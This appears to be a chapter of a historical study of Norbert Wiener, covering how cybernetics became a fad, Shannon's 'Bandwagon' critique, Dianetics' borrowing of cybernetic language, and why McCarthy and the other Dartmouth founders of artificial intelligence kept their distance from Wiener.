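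### Whether the warnings would have reached artificial intelligence

Minsky, Papert and Selfridge would probably have seen more of Wiener if he and McCulloch had stayed friends. No known record shows McCulloch's circle taking up Wiener's warnings about machines. Lettvin's essay on McCulloch and Pitts, Aizawa's entry, and Husbands and Holland's article do not mention anyone in the group doing so. The omission is only modest evidence that nobody did, because these are histories of research and friendship and might easily leave out an argument about unemployment or runaway machines.

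The circle did discuss a question close to one of Wiener's. At the 1952 Macy conference Ashby gave a talk based on his paper "Can a mechanical chess-player outplay its designer?" Eight years later Wiener's case against trusting learning machines relied on the fact that a program could outplay the man who wrote it. But the criticisms that Husbands and Holland report from the 1952 discussion were about efficiency, not about whether the designer could still control a machine that played better than he did. Ashby wanted his machine to find new moves by chance, using something like Brownian motion. Wiesner objected that a random search wastes time by repeating itself. For example, finding a particular card in a pack of 52 takes 26.5 looks on average when going through the pack in order, but 52 when drawing at random and putting each card back. Ashby decided in his journal that he had been wrong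 to emphasize randomness.

McCulloch was also unlikely to pass on Wiener's fears. In 1949 he told psychiatrists in London that he had shown machines could have ideas and purposes, and that he did not think building one with knowledge of its own thinking was "any great matter." He also did not always persuade his listeners. Several members of the Ratio Club found his opening talk disappointing, and Alan Turing, whom he visited in Manchester a few days later, called him a charlatan.

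Selfridge's case suggests that friendship with Wiener would not have been enough. He and Pitts were constantly around Wiener with ideas and plans while Wiener was writing *Cybernetics*, so Selfridge could have heard the first warnings directly. Minsky and Papert could read them in a best seller. If the partnership had lasted, they and Wiener might have had to answer each other in person.

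## How cybernetics became a fashionable word and lost scientific credit

Wiener's first warnings appeared in *Cybernetics*, which reached American readers in the autumn of 1948. The book sold so well that its title became a fashionable word, and businessmen, social scientists and science-fiction writers used it in their own ways. By the 1960s many scientists considered cybernetics a fad.

### A best seller that few people finished

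The American edition of *Cybernetics* went through at least five printings in 1948, according to History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics"*. It had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, according to Stephan's *The Cybernetics Moment*, a review of the historian Ronald Kline's 2015 book of that name, the main history of the vogue. Kline suspects that many buyers never read the book. He calls this the "Hawking effect," after the physicist Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which far more people bought than read. According to American Heritage's *The Geeks Have a Word for It*, the mathematical notation, which appears without warning at about page 60, put readers off. But Wiener's warning about automatic factories was in the introduction, so readers who gave up at the equations would already have passed it.

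Many other people knew cybernetics only from the press. Time reviewed Wiener's Cybernetics in December 1948. The reviewer explained that some calculating machines remember by keeping electrical pulses moving round a closed circuit, and that one kind of human memory may depend on similar rings of nerve cells. Under the heading "Psychotic Calculators," the reviewer reported Wiener's view that some insanity comes from memories that circulate out of control, and that complicated calculators can develop the same fault. This was a reasonable guess about circuits, but the heading made it sound as if machines went mad.

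On 23 January 1950 *Time* put a computer on its cover for the first time. According to History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III*, the artist drew Harvard's newest calculator as a naval officer, above the caption "Can Man Build a Superman?" Howard Aiken had built the machine for the Navy at the laboratory Wiener had refused to visit three years earlier. The magazine predicted that it would have "more effect on mankind than atomic energy," a prediction the Computer History Museum considers too enthusiastic.

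Time's cover story, *The Thinking Machine*, treated Wiener's book as one of the first signs of an explosion of speculation about computers. It called him a stormy petrel who looked more like a stormy puffin, and summarized his forecast of a second industrial revolution. It also reported that many of his colleagues admitted he was a great mathematician but accused him of sensationalism. Time did not name them or say whether they objected to his forecasts or to his comparisons between machines and brains. The charge was in print before Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings* and L. Ron Hubbard published *Dianetics*, so neither book can have started it.

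Time also reported that comparisons with the brain annoyed some computer builders, who deplored McCulloch's analogies. The magazine called Aiken a leader of the conservatives, but he was hardly more cautious than Wiener. He said the machines had a rudimentary form of every attribute of human thinking except imagination, which he could not define.

*You're Not Very Smart After All* (The Saturday Evening Post, February 1950) contrasted the fears of mathematicians and computer scientists with the confidence of the people who built the machines. Those who were afraid thought robots might go insane or help a Hitler or a Stalin rule the world. The builders expected their machines to create hundreds of thousands of jobs, as the industrial revolution eventually had. This answered Wiener's forecast that the average worker would become permanently useless, but it did not address how long the new jobs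 might take to appear.

### The word spreads

According to Stephan, Kline thinks the word caught on partly because it gave a name to technology that made people anxious. If so, Wiener's warnings helped make cybernetics fashionable. *Time* wrote that he had been a "longhair" with a new word three years earlier, and that hard-headed businessmen now listened to him as a prophet.

The fashion reached France quickly. Monoskop's bibliography *Information theory* records that 300 people attended the Paris congress of January 1951, where they could hear 38 papers and see 14 machines from six countries. It also lists five French books by people other than Wiener, published from 1951 to 1955, with *cybernétique* in the title or subtitle.

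Foundations in the 1950s favoured grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics, which gave researchers a practical reason to use the word. Stephan draws this from Kline's evidence but does not count the grants, so it is hard to say how much of the research changed in subject rather than just in description.

Wiener gave social scientists mixed signals. Swann's *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, another review of Kline's book, recounts that the political scientist Karl Deutsch relied on a letter in which Wiener said that machines and social systems followed the "same grammar." But Wiener thought series of social statistics were too short for his theory of prediction. In 1954 he wrote to Herbert Simon and Charles Holt, bluntly dismissing their economic work, according to David Auerbach's review of Kline, *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science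 and Technology.

Swann explains that Wiener objected to social scientists borrowing the mathematics of cybernetics, but not to their using its principles. Although consistent, this position left them with little they could test. Wiener and Rosenblueth had calculated how fast a cat's muscle should contract and compared the answer with their recordings. A sociologist who called a government a feedback system but had no equations for it could not make such a comparison.

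Novelists also drew on cybernetics. Kline names Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo* as examples, and Swann notes that advertisements offered such fiction alongside Wiener's own work. Wiener complained that a considerable part of the public had taken his serious contribution to science "as science fiction and as sensationalism." He had written some science fiction himself, though. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on him lists two short stories that he published in April 1952 under the pseudonym "W. Norbert."

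### Dianetics

Wiener needed a lawyer to deal with Dianetics, the form of psychotherapy that the science-fiction writer Hubbard announced in 1950 and later developed into Scientology. Hubbard introduced it in *Astounding Science Fiction*, whose editor, John W. Campbell, had studied under Wiener at MIT. The Underground Bunker (2018), a website that reports on Scientology, credits Campbell with bringing many elements of cybernetics into Dianetics. It also prints a diagram from Wiener's book beside one that Don Rogers, a Western Electric engineer, drew for an appendix to *Dianetics*.

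Hubbard treated the mind as a calculator that never makes a mistake with the data it has. He blamed bad reasoning on faulty data, namely traces of past experience that he called engrams. He believed the body's cells recorded these from the moment of conception. To erase an engram, a therapist, or "auditor," had the patient return in memory to the original event. Hubbard claimed that less than twenty hours of this did more good than several years of psychoanalysis.

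Gittleson (1950), in *Sacred Cows in Collision*, an essay in American Scientist, judged the theory in Hubbard's *Dianetics* badly engineered even on its own terms. In Hubbard's account, a foetus records speech long before it has an auditory nerve, yet records nothing it might have seen. Hubbard never used the word "cybernetics," but Gittleson thought he had picked up the idea from the fashion of the day and misunderstood it. *Dianetics* sold about 20,000 copies in its first two months, nearly as many as *Cybernetics* had sold in more than a year.

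Alec Nevala-Lee, an Underground Bunker contributor who has studied Campbell and Hubbard, regards the cybernetic language as "a form of branding." Hubbard wrote in the book that the idea of the electronic brain was useful to Dianetics but not vital. Nevala-Lee says that Hubbard removed nearly all of this language after Campbell and Rogers left and he gave up on winning over academics. But *Norbert Wiener, Cybernetics, and Scientology's Foundational Doctrine*, a paper for the American Academy of Religion's November 2026 meeting, explicitly traces a central Scientology doctrine of 1951 to Wiener's work, according to its abstract. Hubbard may have dropped the language of circuits but kept some of the philosophy, in which case "nearly all" is too strong.

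Wiener demanded through his lawyer that the Dianetics Foundation stop using his name and listing him as an associate member. According to Swann, Claude Shannon thought highly of Hubbard, called him a friend and put him in touch with McCulloch. Hubbard's interest in cybernetics therefore came from more than misreading a popular book, and Wiener was more careful than Shannon about who could claim his support.

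### Shannon's "The Bandwagon"

Shannon was much more cautious about his own theory. In 1953 the magazine *Fortune* described information theory as a possible rival to relativity, although Shannon had asked its writer, Francis Bello, to make the opening more modest. *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, tells this story and adds that mentioning information theory, like mentioning any fashionable term, often made it easier to get research money. In December 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked in its journal whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

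Shannon (1956) replied in a single page, *The Bandwagon*. He thought people gave information theory more importance than its accomplishments justified, partly because of its links with "such fashionable fields as computing machines, cybernetics, and automation." He did not object to applying it in other fields, and thought some applications promising. But he argued that information theory is at its core a branch of mathematics, whose results follow by deduction, while the claim that it describes people or societies is a hypothesis that needs experiments.

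A coin shows the difference. Shannon measured the information that a source produces by

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible message. A fair coin produces one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten produces only about 0.47 bits, because its results are easier to guess. Shannon proved that a channel with more capacity than this can carry the results with as few errors as anyone likes, provided that the code deals with long enough runs of tosses. So a line that can carry half a bit per toss is enough. But the theorem leaves open whether a person listening in a noisy room recovers words as efficiently as the best possible decoder would. Shannon's own example was of this kind. If people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, he wrote, that is an experimental fact, and researchers would have to test it under many conditions.

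Shannon also asked his colleagues to put research before exposition and to publish only their best work. *TMI* reports that his editorial and others like it had the intended effect, but offers little evidence beyond colleagues' memories of his character and frustration.

Shannon's criticism applies to cybernetics with some force, although he mentioned it only as a fashionable neighbouring field. Wiener's mathematics of prediction and filtering was as rigorous as Shannon's, but the comparisons that made *Cybernetics* famous, between calculators and brains or between machines and societies, were hypotheses of the kind Shannon meant. Some of them passed a test, as the comparison involving the cat's muscle did. But even the British cybernetician Grey Walter, whom Swann quotes from Kline's book, complained that the theorems of cybernetics had seldom led anyone to discover a new effect or explain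 a puzzling one.

Wiener was also partly responsible for the loose use of "information." Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, points out that *The Human Use of Human Beings* equated the amount of information in a message with its amount of meaning. Shannon regarded meaning as irrelevant to his theory. In the same book, Wiener wrote that a haphazard sequence of symbols could convey no information, whereas by Shannon's measure a completely random source produces the most. The two men had agreed in 1948 that their formulas differed only in point of view, since Shannon measured the uncertainty before a message arrives and Wiener measured the knowledge gained from it. But general readers did not have the formulas, and Wiener's version encouraged them to think that engineers could now measure meaning.

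In June 1956 Wiener answered in the same journal with an editorial, "What Is Information Theory?" Like Shannon, he wanted people to stop using one idea as a slogan. But Shannon advised researchers to stay close to the proven theory, while Wiener urged them to return to "the general statistical concept of communication," of which the measure of information was only one part. This was a fair account of the theory's origins, since Wiener's wartime work on prediction had influenced Shannon. It was less useful against inflated claims, because a wider field gave enthusiasts more ideas to misuse.

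### Engineers drop the name

By the late 1950s it was unclear what "cybernetics" and "information theory" covered. In 1959 the MIT engineer Peter Elias distinguished three meanings of "information theory," one of which was cybernetics. After a 1955 London symposium that ranged from physics to machine translation, David Slepian of Bell Laboratories reported that the best definition of information theory he could get was "the sort of material on this program."

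Kline describes how researchers settled such disputes by dividing the field. Within electrical engineering, Wiener's work became "statistical communication theory" and Shannon's kept the name "information theory." Both lines of research therefore continued without the word "cybernetics," which Stephan says engineers and computer scientists largely avoided after the 1950s. John McCarthy had already avoided it when he named artificial intelligence. By the time the American Society for Cybernetics began in 1964, Stephan writes, many people could already see that enthusiasts had overused the term.

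Swann's reasons for the decline include the frightening image of cybernetics in science fiction, its failure to become a quantitative science, and Wiener's position as an outsider. Auerbach's reading of Kline puts more weight on age, since the leading cyberneticians died and younger researchers had less sympathy for the field. The failure to become a quantitative science is probably the most important reason. Engineers kept Wiener's theorems, but under another name. Shannon's theory survived its own craze because engineers had its theorems to return to, and by the late 1960s they were applying them successfully to communication with spacecraft and computers.

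### The warnings under the same label

On 20 August 1950 two New York newspapers each gave *The Human Use of Human Beings* a full-page review. The Times headline was "A Machine-Eye View of Why We Behave Like Human Beings," and the Herald Tribune's was about an age of machines that think. Gittleson thought these were good headlines with the wrong emphasis, because Wiener's main message was that people should not have to do work that used only a tiny fraction of their brains. She blamed Wiener for some of the confusion. On one page he called the operation of living individuals and of some new machines "precisely parallel," and on the next he protested at treating people like machines.

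Wiener's warnings did not depend on the parallel between machines and brains. The argument he published in 1960 requires only a machine that acts quickly on incomplete instructions, such as a bottle factory that ruins its owner. The article's title leaves out "cybernetics" but includes "automation," which Shannon had also listed as a fashionable field. A scientist who had stopped paying attention to cybernetics could still have judged the argument on its merits, but would have had less reason to read it.

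It is hard to show how often this happened. Neither Swann nor Stephan names a scientist who dismissed the warnings because of Dianetics or the novels. The best evidence of damage is Time's report of early 1950, but Wiener's unnamed colleagues may have been complaining about something else. His failed forecast of mass unemployment gave sceptics a better reason to doubt him than these associations did. Stephan notes that the huge automatic factories came more slowly than Wiener expected.

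In his preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener worried that the book might now seem "trite and commonplace" because engineers had made its methods part of their daily work. He thought the social dangers, meanwhile, had "risen well above the horizon." The methods had indeed spread, and engineers could use them without the name because the mathematics was useful by itself. Wiener's warnings were no help in designing a telephone line or an automatic control, so engineers could take everything they needed from cybernetics and ignore the warnings.

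## Why the founders of artificial intelligence kept away from Wiener

In 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, needed a name for the study of intelligent machines. Many people already called it cybernetics. Ray Solomonoff, who would join McCarthy at Dartmouth the following summer, had told a girlfriend in 1950 that cybernetics had been his chief interest for four or five years. McCarthy called it artificial intelligence instead, and many years later he gave Wiener as one of the reasons.

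### McCarthy's explanation

McCarthy gave his reasons in a mostly hostile review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays edited by Brian Bloomfield. One contributor had named several earlier thinkers as influences on the founders of the field. McCarthy answered that many of them had influenced him only negatively. He had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, because its "concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided." He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as "a guru" or to argue with him.

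The passage already appears in a July 1988 draft, McCarthy (1988), *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, so McCarthy wrote it about thirty-three years after choosing the name "artificial intelligence". In the draft he added that some of the founders "carefully avoided the name" cybernetics to keep their approach distinct from those of Wiener, John von Neumann and Warren McCulloch. He later cut that sentence and kept the one about himself. He may only have been shortening the review, but the remaining sentence is evidence about McCarthy alone.

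A year earlier, McCarthy had explained the name "artificial intelligence" without mentioning Wiener. *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), which he wrote from memory, begins in 1952, when he and Marvin Minsky spent a summer in Claude Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories. Shannon and McCarthy then decided to solicit papers on machine intelligence for a book. Shannon did not want to seem arrogant and ruled out any title that suggested intelligent machines, so the book came out in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so when he had to name the summer meeting, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast."

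He told much the same story in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). He had hoped people would write about artificial intelligence, but only one or two did, and several wrote just about automata. He added that he had no right to complain, because one of those papers, by the logician Stephen Kleene, became famous. He said of the name "artificial intelligence" that "I had to call it something."

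These accounts are compatible, since McCarthy called Wiener only "one of the reasons." But he mentioned Wiener in reply to a writer who had exaggerated other people's influence on him, so he would have been inclined to stress his independence. His disappointment with *Automata Studies* was probably the more important reason. He was editing the book when he chose the name "artificial intelligence," and he gave that explanation on occasions twenty years apart.

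### The documents of 1955 and 1956

McCarthy advised historians of the field to look at old proposals and funders' memoranda instead of guessing what people had thought, and his own recollections should be checked against the same documents. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten men to work together for two months. They based the project on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

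The proposers listed seven topics, including the use of language by computers, neuron nets, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thinking. Under neuron nets they credited McCulloch and Pitts, among others, with considerable work. They did not list feedback as a topic, and they named neither Wiener nor cybernetics. That fits McCarthy's later explanation but does little to confirm it, because Wiener had not worked on most of the topics and they had no particular reason to name him.

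The guest lists are more revealing. Grace Solomonoff reconstructs them from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. At a meeting with the foundation in June 1955, McCarthy and Shannon suggested the British cyberneticians Ross Ashby and Donald MacKay, as well as Oliver Selfridge, who had been close to Wiener. In May 1956 McCarthy told the foundation that Julian Bigelow, who had built the wartime predictor with Wiener, was among those he expected for the whole summer.

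Bigelow, Selfridge, Ashby and McCulloch all came to the Dartmouth workshop, so McCarthy's objection to cybernetics did not stop him from inviting cyberneticians. Wiener was not among the twenty people whom Ray Solomonoff recorded as present. Trenchard More, who attended for three weeks in Rochester's place, made a longer list, ranked roughly by attendance, interest, centrality or suggested attendance. He put Wiener thirtieth out of thirty-two, just below Pitts. Someone may have suggested inviting Wiener, or More may have thought the subject would interest him.

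Scientific disagreement was evidently not enough to make a famous man unwelcome. McCarthy disagreed with von Neumann's approach to intelligence as well as Wiener's, and thought that neither had been as successful as programming a computer to carry out mental processes. Yet McCarthy (1984), reviewing Steve Heims's joint biography of the two men, recalled that everyone had great hopes of a contribution from von Neumann, who was by then too ill to come.

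Wiener might have declined an invitation anyway, because McCulloch came to the workshop in July and Wiener had refused all contact with him for more than four years. Military money would not have been an obstacle, because the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the workshop, as it had paid for Wiener's exchanges with Rosenblueth. The organizers asked for $15,000 and got $7,500, which the foundation's Robert Morison called "a modest gamble." Foundations at the time favoured proposals that mentioned cybernetics, so McCarthy is unlikely to have avoided the word to please his funder.

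McCarthy's recollection that he wanted to avoid Wiener is believable, because he had no obvious reason to invent a motive that flatters nobody, but no known document from 1955 or 1956 records this wish. Grace Solomonoff repeats his explanation, but she takes it from a later book, not from her husband's notes. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, uses unpublished archives and calls the relationships between the three fields complex, and the guest lists support his view.

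### Feedback and search

The scientific disagreement is easiest to see in two small problems. Suppose a motor has to move a mechanical hand to a pencil 40 centimetres away. An analog circuit can represent the remaining distance by a voltage and drive the motor at a speed proportional to it. If the hand's speed, in centimetres per second, is always twice the remaining distance in centimetres, then the distance after t seconds is

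x(t) = 40e^(−2t).

After one second about 5.4 centimetres remain, and after two about 0.7. The circuit needs only a continuous report of the error, not a description of the hand, the pencil or the purpose of the movement.

A computer that has to prove R from the statements P, "P implies Q," "Q implies R" and "S implies R" can work backward by looking for a statement that ends in R. If it finds "S implies R" first, it will try to prove S, fail because no given statement leads to S, and go back. It will then try "Q implies R," which requires Q, and find "P implies Q," which completes the proof because P is given. The program compares and rearranges symbols. Nothing in the problem corresponds to the shrinking distance, and while the program is trying to prove S, it receives no error signal showing that it is going the wrong way.

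Such problems are difficult because there are so many paths to search. If a program has ten choices at each step and a proof takes six steps, there are 10⁶, or a million, sequences to consider. If a good rule of thumb, which computer scientists call a heuristic, cuts the choices to two, there are only 2⁶, or 64. At Dartmouth, Minsky proposed that a program proving a geometry theorem should draw the figure and try to prove only statements that are true in the drawing. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where a new PhD, Herbert Gelernter, had a working geometry program by 1959.

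Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already gone further than anyone else at the workshop. With J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, which Wiener's old teacher Bertrand Russell co-wrote. McCarthy thought Wiener's attempts to apply cybernetics to biology and society produced few results of lasting value because important problems need more than feedback and filtering.

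This criticism is sound, but it concerns feedback and search more than analog and digital machines. A digital computer can easily imitate the motor circuit. It can measure the distance a hundred times a second and move the hand by 2 per cent of what remains each time, which leaves about 5.3 centimetres after one second, almost exactly as the circuit does. The Dartmouth proposal makes the general point under its first topic, that if a machine can do a job, someone can program an automatic calculator to simulate the machine. An analog circuit has no comparably easy way to search for a proof, so someone who wanted one machine for both kinds of problem would reasonably have chosen the digital computer.

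"Analog feedback" is also an incomplete description of Wiener's ideas. Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books that Wiener was fluent in both analog communication, the language of analysis, and digital communication, the language of logic, and meant cybernetics to include both. Wiener had explained in 1940 why computers should be digital. But his best-known mathematics, the theory of prediction, dealt with continuous signals, and his examples of purposeful machines were mostly thermostats, torpedoes and steering gears. A young mathematician who judged cybernetics by these examples would have got the impression McCarthy described.

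McCarthy also claimed that the workshop was the first time anyone had publicly stressed programming computers, rather than building machines, as the key to artificial intelligence. He said that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not thought in those terms, and that this surprised him only in von Neumann's case. He acknowledged that Alan Turing had made the point in 1950. But in about 1979 he asked a historical panel who had read Turing's paper early in their work, and nobody had. McCarthy's claim is slightly unfair to Wiener, who had discussed in *Cybernetics* how to make a computer play chess, which McCarthy wanted as the group project at Dartmouth.

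Ashby's talk on 23 July 1956 illustrated what McCarthy objected to. Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical machine of four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. If a needle swung away from the centre and hit a stop, the machine changed its own connections and tried again until all four needles settled. Ray Solomonoff noted that it had no memory. After it had adapted to a second situation, adapting to the first again took as long as before. Trenchard More noted that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. With ten settings per unit, for example, four units would have 10,000 combinations and eight would have 100 million.

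McCarthy thought that speeding up the search was the only real problem, and according to Ray Solomonoff's notes, Ashby agreed but "has fewer ideas." They agreed more about the problem than about how to solve it. Bigelow's views were even closer to McCarthy's, because both were very wary of talking vaguely and hoping to translate it into machine language later.

McCarthy had adopted his position only recently. He had first thought about machine intelligence in the late 1940s but, by his own account, hardly considered using computers until 1955, when he was converted to the idea during a summer job at IBM. He and his colleagues sent the proposal at the end of that summer. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets and had written his doctoral thesis on the same subject. Breaking completely with cybernetics would have meant giving up much of the founders' own work.

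### What the founders owed to cybernetics

Minsky told McCarthy that Wiener and von Neumann had not influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas, but that Nicolas Rashevsky, McCulloch and Pitts had. The distinction is reasonable, since a person could learn a great deal from these three without learning it from Wiener. Rashevsky had led his own school of mathematical biology, and McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the nerve cell in 1943, before Pitts came to work with Wiener. Minsky's interest then shifted from nerve nets to symbols, largely because of conversations with Ray Solomonoff about machines that improve themselves by learning which combinations of symbols make good predictions. He later wrote that these ideas "completely replaced my older approach."

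Newell and Simon owed less to the workshop, since their group had started about two years before it, and for some years they went on calling their work "complex information processing." Wiener had also bluntly dismissed Simon's economic research in a 1954 letter. Yet their next major program, the General Problem Solver, had something in common with Wiener's account of purpose. It compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. This is feedback applied to symbols instead of voltages. They may not have taken the idea from Wiener, but the resemblance shows that rejecting analog machines did not mean rejecting feedback.

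Among the early artificial intelligence researchers, Selfridge remained closest to Wiener's thinking. At Dartmouth he said that for certain machines "deductive logic is rather useless," and he thought learning required some statistics. McCarthy disagreed. He feared that tracking probabilities would take too much space, and he wanted to express common-sense knowledge in logical formulas. Ray Solomonoff worried that a single bad example could permanently mislead a machine without probabilities. Wiener's approach was statistical, so he would have had allies at Dartmouth on this question.

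McCarthy's preference for digital computers has held up better than his preference for logic. In 1984 he could fairly say that programs for learning and heuristic search had proved more fruitful than machines that imitated the brain. But a column in Communications of the ACM points out that deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks, now underlies the leading systems. These networks run on digital computers and learn by repeatedly correcting numerical errors. The column also argues that before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence," people in what was about to become cybernetics already saw the modern computer as a thinking machine.

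### Shannon and the credit for information theory

Shannon and Wiener had some reason to be rivals, because both had worked out a measure of information in the 1940s. At first each acknowledged the other, Wiener in *Cybernetics* and Shannon in his 1948 paper, where he wrote that communication theory owed much of its basic philosophy to Wiener. But engineers increasingly treated Shannon as the sole founder of information theory, and Wiener's 1956 editorial on the subject also defended his share of the credit.

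The division of credit was reasonable, even if it annoyed Wiener. He had helped establish that communication was a statistical problem, but Shannon had proved the theorem engineers most wanted to use, which gives the amount of information a channel can carry. Shannon's theory also measured information in binary choices, which suited the digital equipment they were starting to build.

Shannon was one of the four Dartmouth proposers, but there is no sign that he objected to Wiener or that this rivalry kept Wiener away. Shannon and McCarthy suggested Ashby and MacKay, and Shannon's main influence on the field's name was to make McCarthy impatient with modest titles.

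Shannon displaced Wiener in communication engineering, where both had theorems about signals, but in artificial intelligence the main alternative to Wiener was Turing's suggestion that people should write programs. A contributor to Bloomfield's book claimed that researchers had equated what a program knows with Shannon's measure of information. McCarthy replied that neither he nor any important pioneer had done so, and that even Shannon had not used the measure in his 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. Shannon did propose applying information theory to computing machines at the workshop. But the theory measures how unpredictable a message is, whereas a program looking for a proof needs a way to choose its next step.

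### Why McCarthy did not want a guru

McCarthy had a personal reason for keeping away from Wiener. In 1984 he wrote that stories about Wiener were often about his constant need for reassurance that his mathematical contributions were outstanding, and added that they were. He also called Wiener "inclined to pontificate" and said that Wiener valued some of his own work more highly than many others did. Von Neumann, by contrast, was popular because he listened to other scientists, clarified their ideas and often solved their problems.

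As a graduate student at Princeton, McCarthy told von Neumann about an idea for representing a brain and its surroundings as two automata, and von Neumann urged him to write it up. McCarthy later decided that the idea was bad and never did. Von Neumann had encouraged him without trying to recruit him, and McCarthy could change his mind without arguing with anyone. He expected something different from Wiener, who had given the whole subject a famous name, had written a best-selling book about it and was twice McCarthy's age. If McCarthy had called his summer meeting a workshop on cybernetics, people would have asked what Wiener thought of it.

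McCarthy's scientific reason explains why he wanted a new name, but it takes his personal reason to explain why he wanted to avoid Wiener while inviting several other cyberneticians. Wiener's quarrel with McCulloch would probably have kept him away in any case. McCarthy is the only founder known to have had this personal reason. Minsky's stated objection was to Wiener's ideas, and Selfridge had been Wiener's friend.

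The founders also did not need Wiener's backing. McCarthy went to MIT on a fellowship in 1957, and in the spring of 1958 he and Minsky met Jerome Wiesner, the head of RLE, in a corridor and asked him for an artificial intelligence project with a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. Wiesner agreed at once and also offered them six graduate students in mathematics, whom he had promised to support on a military contract. Wiener was still a professor at MIT, but he had nothing to do with the contracts that paid for such projects. McCarthy later said that the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had had to persuade committees of mathematicians, physicists and engineers.

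### Methods and warnings

McCarthy knew of Wiener's warning about jobs, at least by 1984. In his review of Heims's book he wrote that Wiener had expected automatic factories to replace most manual labour before 1970, perhaps because he did not see the problems of pattern matching and heuristics. He added that Wiener worried about the resulting unemployment but had few concrete proposals. McCarthy answered the forecast on scientific grounds, since a factory needs more than feedback if its machines have to recognize a part lying at an odd angle or work out what to do when one is missing. His doubts about Wiener's methods were therefore also a good reason to doubt that the factories would come so soon, though not to think that they would never come.

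Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes does not depend on analog machines. He published its fullest version in 1960, four years after the workshop, so McCarthy could not have been avoiding that version when he chose the name. A simpler one was already in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. McCarthy's review did not mention the warning, but he was covering two books in a few pages, and most of what he wrote about Wiener concerned his science and politics.

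The Dartmouth proposal said that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out "self-improvement," but it treated this as a topic for abstract study and did not discuss whether people could keep control of such a machine. The proposal was a request for a summer's funding, so the omission may mean only that there were other things to explain. The surviving notes that Grace Solomonoff quotes are about chess, geometry, learning and search, and nobody in them raises Wiener's warnings.

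McCarthy and his colleagues were thus avoiding a method and, in McCarthy's case, Wiener himself. There is no good evidence that they were trying to avoid his warnings. Their avoidance still kept Wiener out of meetings where someone might have challenged him or corrected his facts. On 6 August 1956 Arthur Samuel spoke at Dartmouth about his checkers program, explaining how to score different moves and how to introduce intermediate goals. He had found that the program played well even when its method of evaluating positions was "seriously wrong." Four years later Wiener based his article in *Science* on this program.

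## Wiener's two reputations, as mathematician and as social critic

The founders of artificial intelligence kept their distance from Wiener. Mathematicians went on honouring him, mostly for work he had finished before the war, but wrote little about his warnings. The wider public knew him through his popular books, and some popular writers found him at least as interesting as his arguments. Stories about his absent-mindedness and moods were part of both reputations.

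### Honours for the mathematician

Wiener shared the American Mathematical Society's Bôcher Prize for research in analysis with Marston Morse in 1933. The prize was then awarded every five years, and Wiener's two main memoirs had come out in 1930 and 1932, so, as Levinson points out, the Society gave him its highest honour as soon as it could. It invited him to give its Colloquium Lectures in 1934 and later elected him a vice-president, but he disliked administration too much to become its president.

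The National Academy of Sciences also elected him in 1933, but he resigned in September 1941. Segal prints his letter to the Academy's president, Frank Jewett, in which Wiener refused to belong to any scientific body with more than one grade of membership. He called medals and prizes "an abomination" because they broke the hearts of the losers, could damage a vain winner, and often reached an old scholar too late to do him any good. Jewett replied that Wiener could do more by staying and using his influence to change the Academy. Levinson remembered that Wiener was also disgusted by the bargaining for votes before elections. He thought Wiener had left quickly, although Wiener had stayed eight years. Wiener traced his dislike of honours to his student days at Tufts, when the honour society Phi Beta Kappa passed him over.

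Wiener distrusted prizes but wanted other people's approval. Levinson wrote that Wiener had stopped fearing death, but that the thought of his colleagues not valuing him was most painful. He hesitated before accepting the National Medal of Science in 1964 because he worried it would compromise his independence. He was surprised to learn that the American Mathematical Society had helped to nominate him, and could hardly believe that a Princeton mathematician had drafted the citation. The citation praised his "marvelously versatile contributions" to pure and applied mathematics, engineering and biology, but did not mention his books on society.

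Segal thought that Wiener received fewer invitations to leading universities than his early work deserved. He blamed Wiener's independence and outspokenness, and perhaps some remaining antisemitism, as Wiener himself believed. But most of those invitations would have been due in the 1920s and 1930s, before Wiener had publicly discussed automatic machines, so his warnings cannot have been the main reason.

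### What the memorials left out

In January 1966 the Society devoted a memorial issue of its Bulletin to Wiener, with nine articles filling 134 pages. Seven of them, totaling 96 pages, deal with branches of his mathematics and its use in communication theory. Pesi Masani's article on harmonic analysis, prediction and filtering takes up 53 of those pages. The other two are a 32-page life of Wiener by Levinson and a six-page article by Rosenblith and Wiesner on his route from philosophy to biology. No article is about his social criticism.

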